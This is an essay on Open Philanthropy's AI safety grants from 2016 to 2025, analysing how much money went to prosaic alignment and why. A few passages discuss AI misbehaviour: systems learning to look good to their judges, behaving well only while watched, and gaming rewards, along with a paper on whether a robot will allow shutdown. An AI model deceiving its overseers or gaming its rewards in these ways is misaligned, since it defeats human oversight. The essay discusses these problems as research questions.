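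Prime numbers are an example. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If two numbers that differ by 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about one case in 430. But if one of them is odd, so is the other, which makes it more likely that both are prime. Correcting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about one in 325. Each new argument improves the estimate without proving anything. The centre wanted a general method for making estimates like this about neural networks, and described finding one as an open problem.

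The first tests on language models had mixed results. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small models would produce a particular word when this was too rare to measure by random sampling. One method searched for inputs that led to the word, and the other extrapolated from the model's internal values without finding any such input. Both were better than random sampling, but searching worked best. This was a setback for the centre, because searching, like Redwood's adversarial training, may miss failures that are too hard to find.

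The approach also depends on whether good explanations exist. In February 2025 Neyman published a conjecture that, roughly, if a computation has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random one, there is a short explanation of that property that a computer can check quickly. If the conjecture is false, a model could behave in a striking way for no reason that anyone could write down, and an alarm based on explanations might not work.

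In November 2025 Neyman reported that theoretical progress had sped up after the centre adopted a more concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's behaviour more accurately than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge to other researchers. The centre's own staff could not yet fully explain some of these networks, which are many millions of times smaller than leading language models.

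The centre had found neither a worst-case solution nor a proof that one was impossible, much as Wei Dai had predicted years earlier when discussing Christiano's approach. But its researchers had replaced a vague problem with several that were more precise, and they could test some of their ideas on real networks.

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. By August 2026, *Paul Christiano*, his profile at MATS (a training programme for alignment researchers), described him as the centre's executive director and a technical adviser to the institute's successor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed the centre. In 2026 the fund recommended at least $775,000 for METR, but its list did not include the centre.

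## What share of the money went to prosaic alignment

From 2016 to 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded about $12.5 million to Ought and Redwood Research, the two organisations on its list that worked mainly on prosaic alignment. This was about 6% of the roughly $215 million it awarded for work on AI in that period, and 15% of the technical grants itemised below. The 15% rises to 38% if university research on machine learning safety counts as prosaic alignment, and to 75% if a $30 million grant to OpenAI counts too.

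### Six years of grants

The table lists Open Philanthropy's AI grants by award year, in millions of dollars. "Other AI grants" is each year's total minus the rows above it. The totals for 2018 to 2020 are approximate.

| Type of grant | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosaic organisations (Ought, Redwood) | – | – | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
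| Agent foundations (MIRI) | 0.5 | 3.8 | – | 2.7 | 7.7 | – | 14.6 |
| University machine learning safety | 5.5 | – | – | 1.8 | – | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| Fellowships for doctoral students | – | – | – | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Company (OpenAI) | – | 30.0 | – | – | – | – | 30.0 |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | <0.1 | – | 0.1 | 55.0 | <0.1 | 0.6 | 55.8 |
| Other AI grants | 0.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 59 | 78 |
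| **All AI grants** | **6.6** | **43.2** | **7** | **63** | **14** | **81.7** | **215** |

The Alignment Research Center does not appear because its first grant came in March 2022.

Most of the university money went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. It received about $5.5 million in 2016 (rounded to $5.6 million in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*) and $11 million over five years in 2021. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university groups, received another $705,000 to support CHAI and pay for machine learning researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, received $1,111,000 over three years for his students at Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists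 robustness, value learning and preference aggregation among their subjects. The row also includes $250,000 for machine learning research at Cambridge.

The largest grant was $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives CSET and the Wilson Center as examples of grantees that advise governments on AI. Most of the other policy grants in the table are far smaller. In September 2021, for instance, Stanford received $78,000 for its AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI, and a Washington think tank received $101,187 to study militarised AI.

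Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' records sometimes differ. Open Philanthropy lists $1 million for the 2021 class of its AI fellowship, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1.3 million. The table uses the lower figure, and the difference is too small to matter here. The table counts the first fellowship class, in 2018, among the other grants.

### Checking the totals

The totals for 2016, 2017 and 2021 come from a dataset of AI safety history compiled in 2026. Those for 2018, 2019 and 2020 can be worked out from *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022), which fits a straight line to the annual totals for 2015 to 2021 and forecasts $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. A line fitted in the usual way passes through the average of the data, so once Grilo's allowance for inflation is removed, the line implies an average of about $31 million a year, or $216 million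 over the seven years. Given the line's slope and how closely it fits the data, the only realistic totals for 2018, 2019 and 2020 are about $7 million, $63 million and $14 million respectively.

Two checks support this reconstruction. The itemised grants for 2019 add up to $62.8 million, almost exactly the total that the statistics imply. Adding about $1 million for 2015, $72 million for 2022 and $46 million for 2023 to the table's total gives $335 million, and an overview of AI safety funding last updated in January 2025 put Open Philanthropy's spending on the subject at about $336 million. All these figures depend on the grants that Open Philanthropy published, so their agreement is evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it would not reveal a missing grant.

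The 2016 total of $6.56 million is plausible, since CHAI, MIRI and AI Impacts (a small group that studies the future of AI) received about $6 million between them. It is exactly what Farquhar calculated that the whole field spent that year, so somebody might have copied the wrong number. But the match is probably a coincidence, because Farquhar counted spending rather than awards.

The 2021 total probably includes more than technical safety. The 2026 dataset lists $81.7 million for technical safety that year, but the technical grants in the table come to only $21.7 million. Grilo counted everything that Open Philanthropy's website filed under AI, including policy, and his statistics fit well if $81.7 million is the total for all of it. Much of the remaining $59 million was probably further support for CSET and other policy work. Treating the whole $81.7 million as technical would understate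 prosaic alignment's share.

The dataset is also a poor basis for calculating the share directly. It contains 79 individual grants from all funders, while Grilo found 107 from Open Philanthropy alone by July 2022. The dataset sorts grants by research area but has no separate field for the recipient. The 2025 overview covers more grants but does not divide them by research method either.

Which grants count as AI grants depends on how the funder labeled them. Grilo found that only three grants in Open Philanthropy's downloadable file had the AI label, so he used the labels on its website instead. Open Philanthropy filed $626,000 for the Future of Life Institute from 2017 to 2020 under global catastrophic risks, although AI was one of the institute's main concerns. Good Ventures lists almost $8 million for forecasting platforms in September 2021 under forecasting. The table excludes these grants,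 and including them would lower the prosaic share of all AI grants by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### What the OpenAI grant was for

OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, and most of its work was on making AI more capable. It approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a general grant of $10 million a year for three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

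Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research its money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", along with analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about the field, get to know leading researchers and make safety a more respectable career.

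Part of Open Philanthropy's argument resembled Christiano's. It thought its work on AI would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Unlike Christiano, however, it preferred a close relationship with a leading developer to supporting any particular line of research, because it found it very hard to plan ten years ahead and thought the relationship would help it respond to many possible situations.

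OpenAI's other large donors also made a grant of this size easier, because Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to supply too much of an organisation's budget. The two organisations had close personal ties. Open Philanthropy's advisers Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

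The $30 million should therefore not all be counted as funding for prosaic alignment, but leaving it out entirely would also be misleading, because Christiano and his colleagues later did some of the best-known prosaic alignment research at OpenAI, including the work on human feedback. The grant was general support, so the amount that funded their research cannot be traced. Each tenth of the grant counted as prosaic alignment adds $3 million to the prosaic total, and just under four percentage points to its share of the itemised technical money.

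### The share on three definitions

The itemised technical grants are the first five rows of the grant table, which come to $81.3 million. The shares are as follows:

| What counts as prosaic alignment | Amount, $ million | Share of itemised technical grants | Share of all AI grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow: Ought and Redwood | 12.5 | 15% | 6% |
| Middle: also university machine learning safety | 31.1 | 38% | 14% |
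| Wide: also the OpenAI grant | 61.1 | 75% | 28% |

Prosaic alignment received a minority of all AI grant money under every definition, largely because so much went to policy. CSET's founding grant alone was more than four times what Ought and Redwood received together. Whether prosaic alignment also received a minority of technical grant money depends on the definition.

The share under the middle definition depends mostly on how much of CHAI's work counts as prosaic, since CHAI accounts for $17.2 million of the $18.6 million in the university row. Much of its research was on how machines can learn what people want, and it was closer to existing machine learning than MIRI's was. But some of it did not depend on how powerful AI would be built. "The Off-Switch Game", which CHAI researchers released in the same month as Christiano's essay, argues mathematically that a robot has a reason to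 let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. This would also be true of a robot built on an entirely new principle. If only half of CHAI's money counts as prosaic, the middle share falls from 38% to 28%.

If all $78 million of the other grants were technical and none prosaic, the narrow share would fall to 8%. This is unlikely, given how much of the 2021 money probably went to policy. Some of the rest certainly went to universities, which would raise the middle share. If $20 million of the $78 million paid for university research on machine learning safety, the narrow share of technical grants would be 12% and the middle share 50%.

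The OpenAI grant and Redwood's grants of November 2021 affect the results more than any others. The next table shows the technical shares without the OpenAI grant, without Redwood's grants, and without either.

| Itemised technical grants included | Narrow share | Middle share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 15% | 38% |
| All except OpenAI | 24% | 61% |
| All except Redwood | 4% | 30% |
| All except OpenAI and Redwood | 7% | 52% |

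The narrow share is below a quarter in every row. In October 2021, with Ought as the only prosaic organisation on the list, it would have been 4%. A month later it was 15%. The middle share is much less stable. It exceeds half if one excludes the OpenAI grant on the grounds that it mostly bought influence and should not count as research of any kind.

Organisations devoted to prosaic alignment received a small share of the money, but research on making machine learning systems safe may have received more than half of the technical research money.

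### Compared with MIRI

MIRI received $14.6 million, 16% more than Ought and Redwood together. The difference was much larger until November 2021. Before then, MIRI had received 4.7 times the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy had given Ought.

This comparison overstates the preference for agent foundations, since MIRI had moved its main focus to other research by 2020. Some of the money was also for activities other than research. For the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy listed a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships among MIRI's planned activities. The grants of 2016 and 2017, when most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations, total $4.25 million. That is more than Ought received by 2020, but only a third of the combined figure for Ought and Redwood.

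The totals for the prosaic organisations have a similar problem. A third of Redwood's money went to its shared office, Constellation. Leaving that out reduces the narrow figure from $12.5 million to about $9.4 million, or 12% of the itemised technical money.

### Awards that last for years

Many recipients spent their awards over several years, so the grant table's figures for a single year are a poor guide to how much each recipient was receiving. In 2018, OpenAI was receiving $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI's grant from October 2017 was worth $1.25 million a year. The table has nothing for either of them in 2018 but has $525,000 for Ought, which gives the false impression that Open Philanthropy had turned decisively to prosaic alignment.

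A grant awarded in one year can also be paid partly in the next. When MIRI announced its larger 2020 award, it explained that about $1.06 million of its 2019 grant was due in 2020. A chart of awards by year therefore makes MIRI's income look more erratic than it was.

Adding up several years reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the two biggest technical awards of 2021 paid mostly for later work. CHAI's $11 million was to last until about 2026, and Redwood's first grants arrived only weeks before the end of the year. If by the end of 2021 CHAI had spent a fifth of its new grant, Redwood had spent a tenth of its money, and everyone else had spent all of theirs, the narrow share of technical spending would be about 6%, compared with 15% of awards. The real figure was probably lower, because Ought still had large reserves.

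By the end of 2021, funders had decided to support far more prosaic alignment research than researchers had yet done. Awards are the better measure of that support, while spending better reflects how much research had been done.

### Other donors

Records for other funders are less complete, but including their grants does not make the narrow share larger. Christiano, Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a few smaller donors gave Ought about $1.2 million in the winter of 2019–20. MIRI received much more from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it $4 million, and an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million. These two gifts came to more than Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in six years.

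Adding these sums to the itemised technical grants reduces the narrow share from 15% to 13% and brings MIRI's known income to about 2.5 times that of Ought and Redwood. The gifts are weak evidence about the merits of agent foundations in 2021, because MIRI had only recently begun winding down its newer research and a large donation can go unspent for years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $5.45 million in 2020 and $19.4 million in 2021, but these totals include work outside AI. Its $1 million grant to David Krueger's group at Cambridge falls under the middle definition. The Long-Term Future Fund spent about $20 million in roughly its first seven years. About half of that went to AI safety, most of it after 2021. The fund received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' grants together would count some money twice.

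The cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, worth about $665 million, should be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator because the institute had not yet assigned the money to any kind of research. The donation is far larger than any other figure, and counting it as AI safety funding for that year would reduce Ought and Redwood's share of the field's money to between 1% and 2%.

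### Research inside companies

Grants also miss the researchers whom companies employed directly. The usual way to estimate this spending is to count safety staff, multiply by a typical salary and roughly double the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. For about 2023, this suggests:

| Company | Safety researchers | Cost per researcher | Yearly spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
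| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |

The ranges are wide because nobody outside the companies knows how many people to count. Someone who trains a model to follow instructions may be doing alignment research, product development or both.

Spending before 2022 was lower, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. Farquhar estimated that companies spent $1.6 million on technical safety in 2016 and forecast $2.1 million for 2017. In 2021, the three companies spent about $11 million if each had a team the size of the smallest in the table, or about $16 million if each had ten researchers. Assuming steady growth from 2017, the total for 2016 to 2021 is between $30 million and $39 million.

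This estimate is a guess based on other guesses, but even the low figure is more than twice what Open Philanthropy awarded to Ought and Redwood. Most of the work was on machine learning systems, so it was prosaic in the sense used here. If we assume the companies spent $35 million, and leave out the grant to OpenAI so that its safety staff aren't counted twice, Ought, Redwood and the companies together account for 55% of the technical total. Including the universities raises the share to 77%.

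The grant table excludes investments in these companies. By January 2025, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors, who bought shares in the hope of profit. Most such investment pays for building and selling AI models, and it would be far larger than every other sum in this section. The table includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI because that was a donation to a non-profit.

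## Why few grants went to prosaic alignment before 2022

No non-profit was devoted to prosaic alignment in 2016, so Open Philanthropy could not have funded one that year. This partly explains why such organisations had received only about 15% of Open Philanthropy's itemised technical grants by the end of 2021. There are other possible causes. Companies employed many of the researchers, Open Philanthropy had few staff who could judge technical work, and it wanted its grants to train new people. It also thought powerful AI was probably decades away, and researchers could run few useful experiments before large language models existed.

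### Few organisations to fund

If a shortage of organisations held down prosaic alignment's share of funding, grants should have followed soon after each one opened, and they mostly did. Ought received its first grant before it had run any serious experiments, and Redwood received $9.42 million about three months after its first project began. The Alignment Research Center received $265,000 eleven months after it opened, but it had only two researchers and was not looking for donations.

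However, the funder had some control over the number of organisations. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley in 2016 and $55 million to start CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown, in 2019. A tenth of the CSET grant would have paid for a group of Ought's size for more than five years. But a new group also needed a leader, and the obvious candidate, Christiano, had gone to work at OpenAI.

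### Researchers on company payrolls

Companies could have lowered prosaic alignment's share of grants by hiring people who might otherwise have started non-profits, and by paying for research that donors would otherwise have funded. Christiano's career fits this explanation well. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and opened the Alignment Research Center in April 2021, within months of leaving. Ought fits less well, since its founder came from Stanford rather than from a company.

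In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a post calling for more research on aligning the newest language models. She wrote that this kind of work had become possible only very recently, and mostly only inside AI companies. Her best example was a 2020 OpenAI project, led by Christiano, that used people's judgments to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. The model wrote better summaries than the people who had written the posts.

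Cotra did not expect companies to do enough of this for commercial reasons. She guessed that the industry spent at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year on training AI with human demonstrations and feedback, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. But companies have good reason to choose tasks that people can judge easily, whereas alignment researchers need practice on tasks that are hard for people to judge. She thought it reasonably likely that without Christiano, nobody would have published a comparable project for another year or so.

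When companies hire prosaic alignment researchers, prosaic alignment's share of grants can fall much more than its share of research. Company hiring is one of the better-supported causes of the small number of grants, because companies probably spent more than twice as much on safety research as Open Philanthropy awarded to Ought and Redwood. Open Philanthropy's decision to seek a close relationship with OpenAI also fits this explanation.

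### Too few people to judge the work

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money. A year later Dewey, who led the technical grants, said that most technical safety research, unlike MIRI's, was not short of money, and that funding it had taken a lot of staff time.

Dewey also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for MIRI's main line of research. If every grant took 100 hours, someone working 1,800 hours a year could investigate 18. At $500,000 each, the size of MIRI's first grant, these would total $9 million, while Open Philanthropy awarded $43 million for AI in 2017. An organisation in this position would likely make a few large grants to people it already knew and leave the details to them, as Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI, the Berkeley centre and CSET. From 2019 it also let a committee set the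 amounts of its grants to MIRI and Ought.

But a shortage of staff at Open Philanthropy should have affected all technical research. MIRI's work was unusually hard to assess, and it still received more than Ought did. Cotra thought funders could judge experiments on existing models more easily than conceptual research, so a funder with few experts had a reason to prefer the experiments. The shortage helps explain why Open Philanthropy made so few technical grants, but it explains less well why prosaic alignment organisations received a small share of them.

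Dewey's remark about money also suggests that more grantmakers might not have helped much. If good researchers already had enough money, the extra grantmakers would have needed to find new researchers to fund.

### Universities and students

Dewey expected most of the value of the early technical grants to come from field-building. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who by then led Open Philanthropy, later gave much the same account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They recalled that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome of advanced AI, so the organisation supported academic research, new institutions to study policy, and training for people who wanted to enter the field. It deliberately funded grantees who disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them.

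Open Philanthropy funded fellowships for doctoral students and supported Jacob Steinhardt's students at Berkeley. In 2021 it gave Stanford $1.5 million over three years for research led by Percy Liang. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would speed up technical progress and "help to build a pipeline for younger researchers".

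The narrow share counts only grants to Ought and Redwood, so it excludes money for a professor's students even if they work on prosaic alignment. The preference for universities therefore lowers this share almost by definition. It explains less about what grantees studied, and it need not reduce the amount of prosaic research, because Steinhardt's students could work on the safety of machine learning systems just as well as Redwood's staff could.

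By 2021 Cotra was arguing for prosaic alignment partly because it could help the field grow. She thought a capable software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and start contributing to experiments on large models, while conceptual research required a rarer kind of judgment. Most of the daily work would be engineering, managing the people who gave feedback, and solving practical problems. One experienced researcher could direct several people doing it.

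Cotra also questioned the common assumption that an extra person is worth most in an empty field. When almost nobody works on a problem, newcomers have no one to learn from, experienced people have no one to hire, and nobody can act on good results. The value of an extra person may therefore rise at first and fall only once the field is crowded. Cotra thought alignment experiments were still near the stage where this value was rising. If she was right, a funder that waited for a field to grow before supporting it could help keep it small.

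### Timelines

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and he was much surer that it was at least 1%. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. The survey he found most useful asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2024, but he gave it little weight.

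Cotra made a more detailed forecast in a 2020 draft report. She estimated how much computing power it might take to train a transformative system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050. Other methods also pointed to the middle of the century. *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, includes a projection from past economic growth that implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

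These forecasts are unlikely to have held the share down, because Open Philanthropy did not treat early AI as a minor concern. When it funded OpenAI in 2017, it argued that its own work would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Christiano guessed that work counts ten times as much if AI arrives early. If so, even a 10% chance of early AI makes that scenario about half of what matters.

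Cotra's median gives less guidance because it doesn't show how likely AI is to come much sooner. Someone whose median is 2050 might put the chance of AI within 15 years at 5% or at 20%. With Christiano's factor of ten, early AI accounts for 34% of an hour's expected value in the first case and 71% in the second.

Whether the forecasts justified the portfolio depends on which grants count as a bet on early AI. If grants to universities count, 38% of the technical money went to machine learning safety, which a funder that gave early AI about half the weight could reasonably defend. The 4% that had gone to Ought by October 2021 would be harder to defend, unless the funder could find nobody else to fund. Timelines therefore do little to explain the small share. They do make the fellowships look more sensible, since a doctoral student who started in 2018 might finish in 2023 and still have 13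 years to work before 2036.

It is also hard to check the portfolio against Karnofsky's forecast because he gave only a lower bound. A commenter on Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) made this complaint, arguing that effective altruists had a record of understating such probabilities in public. "At least 10%" could mean a best guess of 10% or 50%. At 50%, early AI would account for 91% of the value, and a portfolio built largely around policy centres and doctoral students would be much harder to justify.

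### Waiting for language models

Cotra gave a more practical reason why so little of the work she wanted existed. Until about 2019, she wrote, researchers could not use any model that might outperform people at tasks without a clear score, such as giving advice or writing stories. Game-playing programs could beat the best players, but the rules of Go determine exactly whether a program has won. Researchers had mostly settled on their agendas before better language models appeared.

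OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made a different kind of experiment possible. Cotra thought it had absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it imitated whatever kind of writer the prompt suggested. The research problem was how to get its best advice when it had absorbed more medical knowledge than its trainers had. She saw this as a small version of supervising an AI system more capable than its operators.

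One way to study it, which she called "sandwiching", was to choose a model whose ability lay between that of two groups of people. For programming, it would work like this:

1. Expert programmers train the model to solve short puzzles.
2. People who cannot program try to train it to the same standard. They may break problems into parts or use other AI models to explain the code, but they get no help from the experts.
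3. Researchers compare the two results. If the second model is as good as the first, the method has made up for the missing expertise.

The experts are needed only to check the method. Cotra thought that a method that worked for several subjects and several levels of ability might keep working once models were slightly better than every expert. Yudkowsky warned against relying on this, because a method might work only while the AI was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or only while its surroundings resembled its training environment.

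The lack of good language models mainly held back experiments that depended on them. Ought used people in place of language models, and Christiano later found that most of his ideas for building on human feedback needed larger models than he had expected. Theoretical work did not need GPT-3. The Alignment Research Center's main research consisted of arguments about imagined systems, and MIRI had already tried theoretical work on machine learning in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also listed experiments that people could run in 2016. The lack of models therefore explains why one promising branch of prosaic alignment was missing, but someone could have funded the others.

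### Did critics hold the money back?

Open Philanthropy may also have hesitated because other alignment researchers disliked this kind of work. Cotra predicted in her draft that most people at MIRI would find it very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky, who commented on the draft, told her this was unfair. She changed her description of his view to "cautious relative optimism", and he accepted the new wording.

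He still had objections. He thought the central problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, and he had more hope for research that found the model's medical knowledge and got the model to use it than for research that only trained the model from outside. He advised Cotra to describe the problem clearly and leave the method open, because 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work very well. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, worried that researchers who had to make a model useful would spend most of their time on engineering specific to one product. He suggested asking them to make language models answer honestly instead. Cotra replied that this might lead them to correct mistakes that people could easily spot. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point and became more convinced by her proposal.

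John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a more fundamental objection. He expected the most impressive-looking results to come from systems that had learned to look good to the people judging them. Cotra replied that nobody yet knew how hard the problem was, because little effort had gone into it. Wentworth answered that people had dealt with very similar problems for centuries. He compared sandwiching to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, working with a lawyer who does not know exactly what the owner wants. He thought an owner who was also an expert in contracts would still usually get a much better contract. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that better models would be enough, but also a reason to run the experiment, which would show whether the non-experts had failed.

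Cotra also acknowledged that her projects did not directly address the problem of a system that behaves well in training because it knows it is being watched. She thought researchers might first see milder forms of this behavior in weaker models and learn from them.

None of this looks like opposition strong enough to keep money away. Yudkowsky wrote that if he saw a proposal as good as OpenAI's summarising project that Open Philanthropy was not funding, he would write to other funders or perhaps have MIRI pay for it. This suggests that he did not know of many such proposals. Open Philanthropy itself was hesitant. Cotra, speaking only for herself, explained that the organisation was very uncertain whether to prioritise this work and was not accepting applications for it.

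### What changed in 2021 and 2022

Seven months later, Open Philanthropy was accepting applications. Asya Bergal, who posts as abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, published the call on 28 October with Nick Beckstead and others. Cotra helped to write the part on human feedback. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years for each project and set out four subjects:

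- measuring risks, such as systems that find unintended ways to earn their reward, and forecasting how they will change as AI improves
- helping people give good feedback on tasks that they find hard to judge
- understanding the inner workings of neural networks
- making AI systems truthful and honest without making them less capable

The call covered only scenarios in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks, which is close to the definition of prosaic AGI. The call also made experiments easier to run. Applicants could use two freely available language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, and Open Philanthropy offered to pay for OpenAI's new service for adapting its larger models.

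In April 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $14,459,002 in alignment grants. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, 20 of them at universities or research institutes, for an average of about $600,000 each. Open Philanthropy raised the total to $15.7 million in March 2024, and Good Ventures' page of the same title gives $16.6 million after another update in May 2025. The later lists leave out the four people without an institution and add four professors.

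Redwood and the Alignment Research Center received another $12.2 million in 2022, or 17% of the roughly $72 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI that year. The share was 37% with the deep learning projects included. From 2016 to 2021, Ought and Redwood had received 6% of all AI grants, or only 14% with university machine learning research included. Most of the 2022 money came before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November, so public excitement about it cannot have caused the increase.

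Several of the possible causes changed at almost the same time:

| Possible cause | What had changed by 2022 | Grants it could explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few organisations | Redwood and the Alignment Research Center had opened | Grants to those two |
| Company hiring | Christiano had left OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
| Staff time | One call brought in many comparable applications | University projects |
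| Field-building | Little; universities were still favoured | Who received the money, but not the increase |
| Timelines | Cotra's median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040 | All of them |
| Language models | GPT-3 and smaller public models were available | University projects and part of Redwood's work |

The grants to Redwood and the Alignment Research Center support the view that there had been too few organisations to fund. The Alignment Research Center's main research did not use language models, so an earlier lack of them cannot explain the change in its case. Redwood's first project needed a language model, but only a small one.

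Open Philanthropy did not need to wait for new organisations before funding professors, since the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals had already attracted nearly 300 applicants in 2015. Language models are a better explanation, because Open Philanthropy's own call encouraged researchers to use them and came little more than a year after GPT-3. A shortage of staff could also have delayed that call. Its application form asked everyone for a budget and a project description of two to five pages, so staff could compare many projects without investigating each from the beginning.

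The effects of better models and shorter timelines cannot be separated using the events of 2021 and 2022, because GPT-3 both made new experiments possible and gave people a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Cotra wrote in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that transformative AI was plausible within 15 to 30 years and might need very little innovation in techniques. Developers could train one large neural network on many different tasks with human feedback. By then, prosaic AGI was the most straightforward route she could imagine, so she would have had reason to support prosaic alignment even if experiments had not become easier to run.

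A larger budget may also have contributed. Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose from about $14 million in 2020 to $82 million in 2021, and some of Redwood's first funding may reflect this increase. But it does not explain the higher share in 2022, when the total fell slightly. This is also a small test, because it covers one funder over two years and a handful of decisions account for most of the money.

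### How funders judged it later

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called Karnofsky's early view of AI and the investments in field-building "very prescient in hindsight". He and Oehlsen also wrote that predicting a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had felt very bold in 2016, but that some of Open Philanthropy's early views now looked accurate or even conservative.

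If Open Philanthropy's 10% estimate for early AI was too low, it should also have given more weight to the research that would matter most if AI came early. Field-building could still have been a good choice, because students trained in 2018 were available when AI improved. But Berger's main example of successful training was the MATS programme, and Open Philanthropy's large grants for MATS date from 2022. The programme's success is much weaker evidence for the fellowships and university grants of earlier years.

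Berger and Oehlsen's explanation that there were few obvious things to fund also needs some qualification. Their example was a 2020 post by their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who did not know whether tighter regulation of AI would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them. This uncertainty was about policy, and Open Philanthropy had responded to uncertainty about policy a year earlier with its largest AI grant, which paid for a new institution to study the subject. It could have responded to uncertainty about alignment in the same way, by funding a laboratory for prosaic research, if it had found someone to run one.

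People outside Open Philanthropy have also emphasised the models. The 2026 dataset of AI safety history calls 2020 and 2021 the "prosaic turn" and attributes it to the growing belief that powerful AI would come from large neural networks. It also shows that money and research attention rarely arrived together and were often years apart. The grants for the deep learning projects came less than two years after GPT-3, a fairly short delay for an organisation that first had to decide whether to fund this kind of research.

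In 2016 Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make. He described a very different situation in an October 2025 interview, published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that safety work had once been frustrating and given people little feedback, but that there were now many concrete projects with clear goals. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy had invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them in five months, nearly three times its original award for deep learning projects in 2022. Companies were still competing for people who could do this work, and Karnofsky had moved to Anthropic.
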